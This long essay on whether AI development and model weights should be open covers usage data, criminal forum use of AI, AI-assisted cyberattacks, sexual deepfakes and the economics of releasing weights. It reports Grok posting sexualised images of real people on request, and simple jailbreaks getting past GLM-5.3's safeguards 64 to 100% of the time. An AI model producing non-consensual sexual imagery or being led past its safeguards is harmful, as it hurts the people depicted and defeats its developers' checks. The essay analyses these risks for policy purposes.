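In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers both the danger of too many powerful developers and the danger of only one. He distinguishes the control problem (how to make an AI do what its designers intend) from the political problem (how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good).

If all developers can use the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers will then have nearly the best AI, and no single one is likely to get far enough ahead to monopolise the benefits. Bostrom counts this as an advantage of openness. But a developer with a large lead can slow down without losing first place. In his example, safety work takes six months after the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, whereas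 one with a month's lead would fall behind a rival that skipped it. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 65% with ten competitors and 88% with twenty. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but here developers may understand the danger and accept it because they fear losing.

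Altman hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, because AIs built from the same published code may all have the same flaw. Even if humans stayed in control of these AIs, some technology might give attackers a large advantage, and many independent groups would find it harder than a few to agree on restraint.

It is less clear whose influence openness would increase. If computing power is the main obstacle to advanced AI, openness favours governments and wealthy companies, which can afford it. If the obstacle is one last discovery, openness improves the chances of a small group, since it can build on everyone else's work.

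Bostrom tentatively concludes that openness has mostly good effects in the near term, but that publishing code and scientific results could increase the risk of catastrophe when AI becomes very advanced. He favours openness about safety methods and developers' goals. Outsiders could then help find dangers the developers had overlooked, without being able to build the system themselves. He had also suggested elsewhere that a developer could publish everything at first and stop later. But he points out that this gives up much of the protection against monopoly, because others can't rely on a promise to share if the developer can withdraw it.

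The case for a large lead assumes that the leader would use it to improve safety. The leader could also use the time to make its position permanent, and the experiments on power give little reason to be confident about which it would do. Much of the spare time in Bostrom's example may already be gone, since the leading developers are now so close together.

### Chlorine in Iraq

Restriction also takes technologies away from people who need them. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to their vehicle bombs in late 2006 and 2007. Shrapnel still caused most of the casualties, but the government restricted the supply of chlorine, which Iraqis used mainly to make drinking water safe. Margaret Kosal, who studies technology and security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told a workshop that the restriction led to many deaths from cholera, according to the National Academies' *Reflections on the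 Democratization of Emerging Technologies at Scale* (2020).

"Many" may be an exaggeration. The World Health Organization counted about 4,700 confirmed cases and 24 deaths in Iraq's 2007 cholera outbreak. Some people presumably died without being tested, but war and neglect had also damaged pipes and treatment plants, so it isn't clear how many deaths the restriction caused. Still, the restriction mostly harmed households without clean water, and very few of them had anything to do with the bombings. The bombers lost little because they still had their explosives.

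Unlike weapons-grade uranium, which hardly anyone needs but a nuclear attacker can't do without, chlorine is widely needed, and attackers can usually use something else. Even so, the Iraqi government could have restricted access to chlorine without leaving waterworks short of it, by guarding deliveries and checking that the waterworks used what they received.

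## Who uses AI models, and for what

The company behind a closed AI model handles every request and can use software to sort them by subject. We therefore know a good deal about ordinary use of the biggest chatbots, less about misuse, and very little about what people do with models they download.

### Ordinary use

OpenAI staff and academic economists used software to classify more than a million messages that adults with consumer accounts sent to ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, between May 2024 and mid-2025 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). By mid-2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Over 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of messages, programming about 4%,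 and relationships and personal reflection about 2%.

Most of these users seem to have harmless, self-interested aims, such as getting a recipe, a better cover letter or an explanation of homework for themselves or their families. Idealism is much harder to identify in the data because the categories describe the task, not the motive. For example, a request to polish a letter could come from a charity, a job applicant or a scammer.

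Later studies have the same limitation. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) separates work from everything else, and its example of a work message is a request to rewrite a complaint to a personnel department. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) puts work at a non-profit in the same category as building a game that might improve the user's earnings. Even if researchers used software to look for idealism, it might not recognise it. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a classifier agreed well with human judges about whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal life. But when it classified a user as expressing something rather than asking a question or requesting a task, it was right only 35% of the time.

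In Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude, a little under half of the conversations sampled in February 2026 were for work, 42% were personal and 12% were for coursework.

For open-weight models, some of the best data come from OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to hundreds of models. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published an analysis of 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025. Role-play and storytelling made up just over half of the open-weight traffic, and programming came second. About 15% of the role-play was adult content. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and hobbyists, so they are not typical of the public, and the analysis leaves out models that people run on their own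 computers.

This evidence doesn't suggest that users as a group are acting on high moral ideals or trying to cause harm. It does support the third premise, that most uses are good, if "good" means useful to somebody and harmless to others. But the ChatGPT study can't be used to estimate how many users are malicious, because it excluded accounts that OpenAI had banned.

### Misuse that companies detect

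Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but it didn't publish the number of active accounts alongside that figure. The two numbers together would be a good starting point for estimating the share of users banned, though one fraudster may open hundreds of accounts.

OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for them in the first half of 2025, or roughly one for every 9,000 weekly users. The number of reports was about 80 times what it had been a year earlier. This increase doesn't mean that users' behavior worsened that much, because ChatGPT also had many more users, they could upload more images, and OpenAI was checking more of what they uploaded.

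OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This gives some support to the premise about containment, but the estimate comes from the company that sells the product, and it measures uses rather than losses.

The share of use that is harmful depends on how people get access, even if the model is the same. To build a dataset called WildChat, academic researchers offered free use of ChatGPT, without an account, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Automatic filters flagged over 10% of the users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. People who wanted to write erotica anonymously had an obvious reason to choose this version. Much of what they wrote probably hurt nobody, so the 10% isn't a measure of harm, but it does show that the terms of access affect who uses a model.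 The Australian study also draws on WildChat, so its users may be unusual in the same way.

These counts also leave out how much harm each malicious user does. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group made up a negligible share of Claude's users and probably of its use. It could still have done a large share of the harm, though outside researchers doubted that AI had helped it as much as Anthropic said.

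### What criminals tell one another

Companies see only the misuse they detect, and security firms have a commercial reason to make it sound frightening. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked at what people in the criminal underground told each other. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of forums and chat channels about cybercrime. They searched it for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025.

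Many of these threads have little to do with AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model", and a single matching post brought in the whole thread. Software grouped the threads by topic, and two of the researchers closely analysed about 3,200. One of them read over 20,000 more.

The title refers to two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", AI agents would do the work of a criminal gang, and one person could buy the whole system ready-made. In "vibercrime", chatbots would help with routine programming and bring more beginners into cybercrime, which would otherwise stay much as it is. Hughes and colleagues found traces of both, in much more mundane forms.

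Beginners gained very little. Until late 2024, developers advertised "Dark AI" chatbots supposedly built for crime. Forum members were fascinated by them and kept asking for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that novices had learned to make working tools with them. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products conceded that it was just an ordinary chatbot without restrictions. Benoît Dupont and two co-authors, who analysed 160 forum threads, also found very little successful use of such products.

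This makes sense if programming was never the main obstacle. Cybercriminals mostly rely on scripts written by others, which beginners can buy or get free. Their harder problems are finding customers, avoiding detection and getting the money out. Novices also valued learning from other people on the forum and disliked the idea of talking to a machine instead. Experienced programmers found chatbots useful, but largely in place of web searches for error messages.

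Criminals took up AI where they had already automated their work and earned very little from each attempt. They used it to run social media bots, write messages for romance scams, and fill junk websites that they pushed up the search rankings to earn advertising money. They still had to do a lot by hand. Some also found that AI was ruining their business. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from the junk websites, so the owners produced even more pages to make up for it. Romance scammers complained that victims had become suspicious and that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of to them.

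A lot of what forum members did with AI was legal. Their success stories about programming came largely from day jobs and hobbies, and one popular scheme was using ChatGPT to help write e-books for sale. The earlier formula for the use share is clearly too pessimistic for AI. It assumed that everything a malicious user does with a technology is harmful, but a fraudster may also want help with a recipe.

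In a revised version of the paper, Hughes and colleagues added threads up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290, and read 575 from the newer sample. Forum members had now taken up Claude for programming on a large scale, as legitimate programmers had. But newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people kept announcing finished projects that then made no money. The researchers suggest that the worst effect of AI on cybercrime may eventually be indirect, if skilled programmers who lose their jobs turn to fraud.

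This is the best evidence available on ordinary cybercriminals, but it covers only forums that anybody can join. Organised gangs and government hackers don't discuss their work there, and someone with a profitable new method has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues answer that successful methods normally lead to a trade in tools and tutorials, which they looked for and didn't find. That is a fair argument about methods that spread, but a few groups could still be succeeding without sharing theirs.

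When the researchers had an AI model pick out threads about AI-assisted programming, it found long, detailed discussions that gave "a wholly misleading characterisation of activity" on the forums. A random sample was duller but much more representative. The same caution applies to the case studies in companies' threat reports, which were also chosen because someone found them striking.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

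Hughes and colleagues' main advice to governments and companies was "don't panic". On 24 November 2026, four and a half months after their last data, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns software in which AI agents do much of the work. Security professionals developed it to test their clients' defences, and attackers have now adopted it, much as they did Cobalt Strike. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the availability of this software together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

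The agency described familiar kinds of attack on old weaknesses that organisations should already have fixed. The tools made these attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but gave attackers no ability that they couldn't have got elsewhere. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who said that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

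The two accounts could differ for several reasons. The simplest is timing, because the forum data end in July and the rise the NCSC describes began in September. Hughes and colleagues had said that criminals would probably adopt agents once legitimate companies got them to work reliably, and that a major innovation might later spread beyond its niche.

The two also looked at different people. Forum posts are mostly evidence about small-time offenders, while the NCSC hears from organisations that have been attacked. Martin writes that the FBI had linked the most prominent of the new tools to state-sponsored groups as well as criminals. A rise among capable attackers could be almost invisible on a public forum.

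The most important change may be that newer software can complete a task with much less direction. A chatbot in 2024 answered questions, so a novice had to know what to ask and how to correct the mistakes. The newer software is more like dynamite than a chemistry textbook, and the finding that novices gain little may already be out of date for some kinds of attack. This is uncertain because the NCSC's warning doesn't establish how skilled the attackers were, and someone still has to set up the software and profit from the result.

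Neither Johnson nor Martin gives the number of attacks, let alone compares it with the number of people using the same models for other things. Part of the increase could also come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI, particularly as these tools are "noisy" and easy to detect. I would not put much weight on this explanation alone, because organisations across several sectors reported incidents.

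The rise doesn't require more malicious people. Suppose that 1,000 attackers each have time to probe ten organisations a month, and that software lets each of them probe 1,000. Their monthly attempts go from 10,000 to a million. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the number of victims goes from ten to 1,000, while attackers' share of users stays the same. Because each attempt takes less of an attacker's time, small organisations that weren't worth the effort before also become worth attacking.

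The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. That supports the premise about containment, but only for organisations that follow such practice. David Chismon, one of the post's three authors, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences weren't yet mature. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth. Defenders can do damage too, and Johnson reports that American policymakers were worried about outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to repair flaws found with AI.

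In December the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The agency had evidently become less calm than the forum researchers, though in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it still considered AI unlikely to change what attackers want.

### Sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of real people, were used mostly for abuse almost from the beginning. The name comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without the consent of the people in them, all of whom were women.

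Deeptrace counted only the videos it could find, so its count misses those that people made for fun and sent only to their friends. But the pattern makes sense. Film studios could already put one person's face on another's body, though slowly and at great expense, and most other people had no pressing need to do it. For ordinary users, the main new thing the technology could do was put a particular woman into a pornographic video. Like the untraceable tool imagined earlier, it therefore appealed mainly to people with bad intentions.

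Later tools made this easier. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute studied small downloadable add-ons that make an image model produce pictures of a particular person. They found almost 35,000 add-ons for identifiable people, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted women, from celebrities to people with a small following on social media. Many had labels showing that their makers intended them for sexual images, although this broke the rules of the websites hosting them.

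The 15 million downloads are too many to attribute to a few unusually wicked people, but they don't measure what people made. A download may have led to no images, an innocent portrait, or thousands of images. The figures also cover only one type of add-on, so they don't show that most use of open image models is abusive.

The worst episode so far involved a closed model. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of the roughly 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65% of about 4.6 million images posted over 11 days were sexualised,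 including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Neither estimate measures how many of the people had consented, and the campaign group used a broader definition. Even the lower estimate is about 1.8 million images in little more than a week. X's owner, xAI, first limited the feature to paying users. After several governments threatened action or blocked Grok, xAI said it would stop such editing of real people.

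Hughes and colleagues compare Grok with the underground market. In 2023 someone on a forum was selling fake nude images for a dollar each, which suggests that making them still took some skill or trouble. Grok let untrained users make them at the press of a button. A provider can stop abuse of a closed model, as xAI eventually did, but if it chooses not to, it can cause more abuse than specialists ever did.

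The episode also poses a problem for the first premise. Nobody knows how many people made the requests, but many presumably had no criminal record and would have returned a lost wallet. People returned the wallets partly because keeping one felt like stealing. A woman may well experience a request typed under her photograph as assault, but it may not feel that way to the stranger typing it when others are doing the same and treating it as a joke.

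### A biology trial with novices

For biological weapons, the worry is only about the share of uses that are harmful. Nobody knows of a case of AI enabling an untrained person to produce a dangerous virus, but researchers can test whether AI makes novices more capable in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Both groups then spent up to eight weeks on harmless tasks that require some of the same practical skills as producing a virus.

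Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference far too small to be meaningful. This seems to support the view that practical skill is hard to get from written instructions, even when people can ask an AI questions.

With only nine successes in all, however, the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. Hong and colleagues pooled these results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

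The models are also out of date, because AI has improved greatly since mid-2025, when they were the best available. But the participants' task was easier than a terrorist's, because they had a properly equipped laboratory and didn't need to hide from the police. The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have some training, who may be more dangerous because they need less help.

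The result is therefore good evidence against the claim that chatbots in 2025 could turn almost anybody into a competent virologist, but weak evidence about smaller effects and about the models of late 2026. Smaller effects still matter because they would add to the number of capable people.

### Predictions about terrorism

Terrorists use AI, mostly for more ordinary purposes. CSIS expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses, because AI makes persuasive text, images and translations much easier to produce. This fits the old pattern of terrorists adopting new means of communication quickly but new weapons slowly. However, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has integrated AI into combat as well as its daily operations. If other groups do the same, the pattern will become less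 reassuring.

Antonia Juelich also worked with Stephen Casper and others on the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what could have caused it. Casper and colleagues examine how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may happen.

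Falsifiable predictions improve on most writing about terrorism and technology. Cronin's list of traits can be made to fit almost any attack after it happens, as with the smart glasses in New Orleans. Predictions published in advance can be clearly wrong, which gives readers a reason to trust the reasoning behind them less.

They can test only part of the question, though. A decade without an attack would neither confirm nor refute predictions about how the first one will happen. If one happened as predicted, it would support the explanation of how such attacks happen, but a single attack would be too small a sample to show whether to expect another within a year or within a century.

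### Why downloaded models are hard to study

Most evidence about AI use comes from records stored on someone else's computer. When people download a model and run it at home, the developer has no record of their requests, so it can't sort them by subject or even count the users.

Download figures are a poor substitute for usage data. One person may download a model ten times while setting up a server, and another may download it once and copy it for a thousand colleagues. Customers who rent access to an open model from a company never download it. OpenRouter has data on some of this rented use, but the people who care most about secrecy have the most reason to avoid OpenRouter.

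Many people who run AI models on their own equipment have good reasons. Hughes and colleagues ran an open-weight model from OpenAI on their own equipment for four days to sort forum threads for a study of crime, because they didn't want to send sensitive data to an outside company. OpenAI couldn't know that they were using its model for this. Doctors, lawyers and dissidents may want the same privacy, but fraudsters may want it too.

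Banning malicious users from closed models can raise the share of malicious users on open ones. Suppose a closed service has 100 million users, of whom 100,000 are malicious, and an open model has a million users, all well-meaning. If the service bans every malicious user and a tenth of them move to the open model, about 1% of the open model's users will be malicious, ten times the original share on the closed service. If all of them move, the share will be about 9%. In both cases, no one has become more malicious, and the total number of malicious users does not increase. We don't know how many banned users move to open models, or how much less harm they do with a weaker model.

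Researchers can still learn something about how people use downloaded models by counting fake images, reading criminals' forum posts and examining hacked computers. Broekaert and Clarke single out open-source models as a difficult problem for counterterrorism agencies. Hughes and colleagues note that police can watch for criminal use on hosted chatbots but may notice someone running a model at home only after that person has done harm. The evidence from such traces is nearly all about misuse, however, because someone who uses a private model to draft a will or translate a poem leaves nothing to investigate. We may therefore know of a growing number of abuses of open models without knowing what share of their use is abusive.

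## What follows for releasing model weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and it has no reliable way to find out who is using them. It therefore has to guess who will use them when it decides whether to publish. Most of the evidence about users comes from closed models, which may attract different people.

### What changes once the weights are public

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews what researchers know about the risks of AI, with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes publishing weights as irreversible. Websites that host models can delete a dangerous one, which deters many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. Faults are also harder to repair, because the provider of a closed model can fix a weakness for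 every user at once, while someone running a downloaded copy may never install the update.

Safeguards are much easier to remove from a downloaded model than from a closed one. Somebody with the weights can run the model without the separate programs that screen requests and answers, and can train it on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Attackers also get past the safeguards on closed models at a high rate, but they have to send their requests to a company that may notice them.

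The lack of central control also does a lot of good. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models, taken from a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. Nobody can withdraw the models or monitor their use, but more people can get access to them, customise them more, and adapt and run them on their own equipment. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities and small countries will never build one. They can still adapt an existing model to a minority language or to writing medical notes, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company. Outside researchers can examine the model more closely than a provider might allow, though they may still miss its faults. They usually can't see the training data, because most developers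 who publish weights don't publish the data.

Even if anyone can download a model, few people may be able to run it. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Most people who want to use it will have to go through a company that rents out the hardware, and that company could monitor them. Releasing weights therefore removes monitoring more completely for small models than for the largest ones, at least until somebody makes smaller versions of the largest models or the chips become cheaper.

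### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued that we should judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines, textbooks and other means. If a model writes phishing emails no better than any free chatbot, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if criminals use it every day. The marginal risk could be large, even if hardly anyone misuses the model, when it is the first that can guide a beginner through a step in making a pathogen that used to require an expert.

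The idea is sensible but hard to apply, because the answer depends on what the model is compared with. A model may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine, a little to what they can do with last year's open models, and nothing to what they can do with a closed model whose safeguards they know how to bypass. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each raise the existing risk of a serious attack by 10%, together they raise it by about 160%, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

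Competition makes this worse. If two companies plan to publish equally capable models in the same month, each can argue that its release adds no risk because the other model will be available anyway. Each may be right, yet the two releases together could do considerable harm. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test for a single developer's decision but a poor one for an industry-wide rule. A government writing such a rule should compare a world with all the releases to a world with none.

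### Who gains most from a release

Commey asks how much a release adds to what different groups can do. A sophisticated adversary is a state, criminal group or other well-resourced actor that can get a capability in several ways, such as stealing weights, buying access through an intermediary or training its own model. An opportunistic misuser has few resources and acts mainly when access is cheap and easy. The defenders in Commey's analysis are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

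Suppose that a developer withholds a model, and that a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year. The group then waits 1/*λ* years on average, and the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If the developer had published the weights, the group would have had the model from the start. So the release adds, on average,

*q* × e^(−*λt*)

to what the group can do after *t* years, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group.

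In Commey's baseline, *λ* is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who wait about 13 months on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17 months. Opportunistic misusers usually have even fewer substitutes, so their *λ* is close to zero in the extreme case. The table shows how much a release adds if the model is equally useful to everyone and *q* is 1.

| Group | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
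|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Opportunistic misusers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows contain an argument for release. Withholding the model hinders defenders more than it hinders sophisticated adversaries, because those adversaries are better at getting round the restriction. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries than to defenders, which narrows the gap after two years to 0.16 against 0.23 but doesn't close it.

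The bottom row is the main argument against release. Suppose that a unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. After two years, the release prevents 0.25 units of harm and adds 0.15, a net reduction of 0.10. But opportunistic misusers gain a full unit of capability, so the release reduces harm overall only if they do less than a tenth as much harm with each unit as sophisticated adversaries do. That is plausible for cybercrime, where beginners seemed until recently to get very little out of AI, but it would be reckless to assume it for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

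This sum leaves out the good that ordinary users do with the model, which favours release, and the fact that a released model can't be recalled, which counts against it. Commey doesn't claim that the formula settles the question, and gives examples in which the argument for release fails. If defenders find substitutes quickly (*λ* = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (*λ* = 0.2), then after a year the release benefits adversaries nearly four times as much as defenders. Adversaries can also gain more than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, even when adversaries would have found a substitute sooner.

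Commey then builds a larger model that includes the ordinary benefits of access and the disadvantage of not being able to undo a release. It compares keeping an AI model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards that users can remove, and publishing it immediately with almost no safeguards. With the baseline numbers, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of about 20 months, but immediate release with safeguards is close behind. Across the 2,048 combinations of numbers Commey tried, immediate release with safeguards came first in 44%, the head start for defenders in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18% and release with almost no safeguards in 7%.

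These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Keeping the model closed came first in 32% of cases with wider ranges and in 8% with narrower ones. The ordinary benefits of openness affected the ranking at least as much as adversaries' speed in finding substitutes did. Commey varied the size of those benefits but always assumed that open weights brought more of them than closed access, so the analysis can't be used to argue that they do.

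### How well the assumptions hold

Commey chose the baseline rates for illustration and didn't estimate them from data. Nobody has measured how long a criminal gang or a small hospital takes to find a substitute for a model it can't have. The closest evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which compares open and closed models on hacking tasks. According to Commey's summary of its July 2026 figures, the best open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But a hospital might need years to start using an open model after its release, while a gang with a stolen account for a closed model might not have to wait at all.

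The weakest assumption is that opportunistic misusers would never find a substitute. If open models are only months behind closed ones, somebody else will probably publish an equivalent before long, and opportunistic misusers can download that instead. Withholding a model would then mostly delay misuse. If an equivalent takes a year to appear on average, so that *λ* is 1, the release adds only 0.14 to what these misusers can do after two years, instead of 1.

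A year could still matter a great deal, but the formula leaves this out because it compares only what groups can do on a particular date, not what they did before it. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic in its first six months, the harm is no smaller because other people would have had an equivalent by the second year. And the equivalent will appear only if another developer publishes it, so each developer would be using the others' expected releases to justify its own.

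The formula also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. But one release can supply everyone on the same day, as happened when the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Adversaries then have an advantage only if they can get a model in ways other people can't, such as theft. If that is rare, withholding a model may delay adversaries and defenders by about the same amount.

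Commey prefers removable safeguards on the assumption that sophisticated adversaries will remove them but many opportunistic misusers won't bother. In the baseline, the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. But one skilled person can remove them and upload the altered model, and then nobody else needs that skill. Cybercriminals already rely mostly on scripts that other people wrote. Removable safeguards may therefore become much less effective after a few weeks, unless hosting websites keep deleting the altered copies.

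### The letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and the technology industry objected in an open letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had signed along with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others. OpenAI's signature was surprising because days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as siding with Anthropic against researchers and start-ups that wanted broad access. The letter also defended distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, and Willison found only that part of the letter surprising.

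Replying for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some markets and give customers more control, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The second claim is the premise about containment, and Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

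But he worried less about open weights than about an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI and using it for conquest or repression. He pointed out that such a government could train its model in secret and never publish it. Commey's model is consistent with his view. If a hostile state already has an equivalent, withholding a model doesn't slow that state down and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

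Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya replied that his fears about cyberattacks were credible, but that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated actors. It wanted regulators to consider a model's capabilities and risks rather than its openness alone, which is close to what Amodei had proposed. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others were more critical, saying that greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the biggest companies from competition.

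That suspicion is reasonable, but the signatories have interests too. Commey points out that a company that publishes weights can win customers or undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by the misuse. Neither side's preference is good evidence of what would be best for everyone else.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that nobody has admitted to leading the side against open weights. Some officials in the Trump administration lean against them because they distrust China, but they have not asked for a full ban. Supporters of open models say that bad people will get them regardless, so good people should have them for defence. Altman made the same argument in 2015, except that the current version assumes nobody can keep the technology from Dr. Evil.

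Since a ban has so little support, the main disagreement is about what to do when tests are inconclusive. Amodei wants to use tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. According to Zhang, Anthropic admitted that month that it couldn't confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers could publish a great deal if they were allowed to release any model that hasn't been shown to be dangerous, but they might not be able to publish any very capable model if they first had to show that it was safe. Amodei doesn't make clear in his reply which rule he wants.

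### Concentrated power

Elizabeth Seger's argument about concentrated power came up again in October in a Newsroom America article (2026) on the dispute over open models. Her argument requires only the premise about restricted access, that sole control of AI by a few companies or governments would be worse than wide access. Seger also helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, so she is aware of the risks.

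For people who worry about concentrated power, it is an advantage that released weights can't be recalled. A provider can raise its prices, cut off a country or change which topics its model covers, and its customers can do little about it. Nobody can do this to a newspaper that runs a copy on its own computer. Bostrom thought that a promise of openness gives little protection if the developer can withdraw it, but a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

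However, publishing weights spreads power less than it seems to. People who download Kimi K3 still need the chips to run it, and they can't make its successor. They depend on a few developers, most of them currently Chinese, to keep publishing new models. If those developers stopped, everyone else would keep the old models and gradually fall behind.

The argument also doesn't require anyone to publish the most capable model immediately. A newspaper or a small country could stop depending on a provider by running a published model some months behind the best, if that model does what it needs. Somebody who fears both epidemics and monopolies could therefore support publishing most models and holding back the few with the most dangerous capabilities. This compromise would fail if political or military power depended mainly on having the best model, as Amodei fears.

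### GLM-5.3

The general argument soon had a test case. In April 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Four months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

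Z.ai gave the model to selected partners first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published the results of Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* on 29 September, about a month after the weights came out. In these tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but that defenders could benefit as well.

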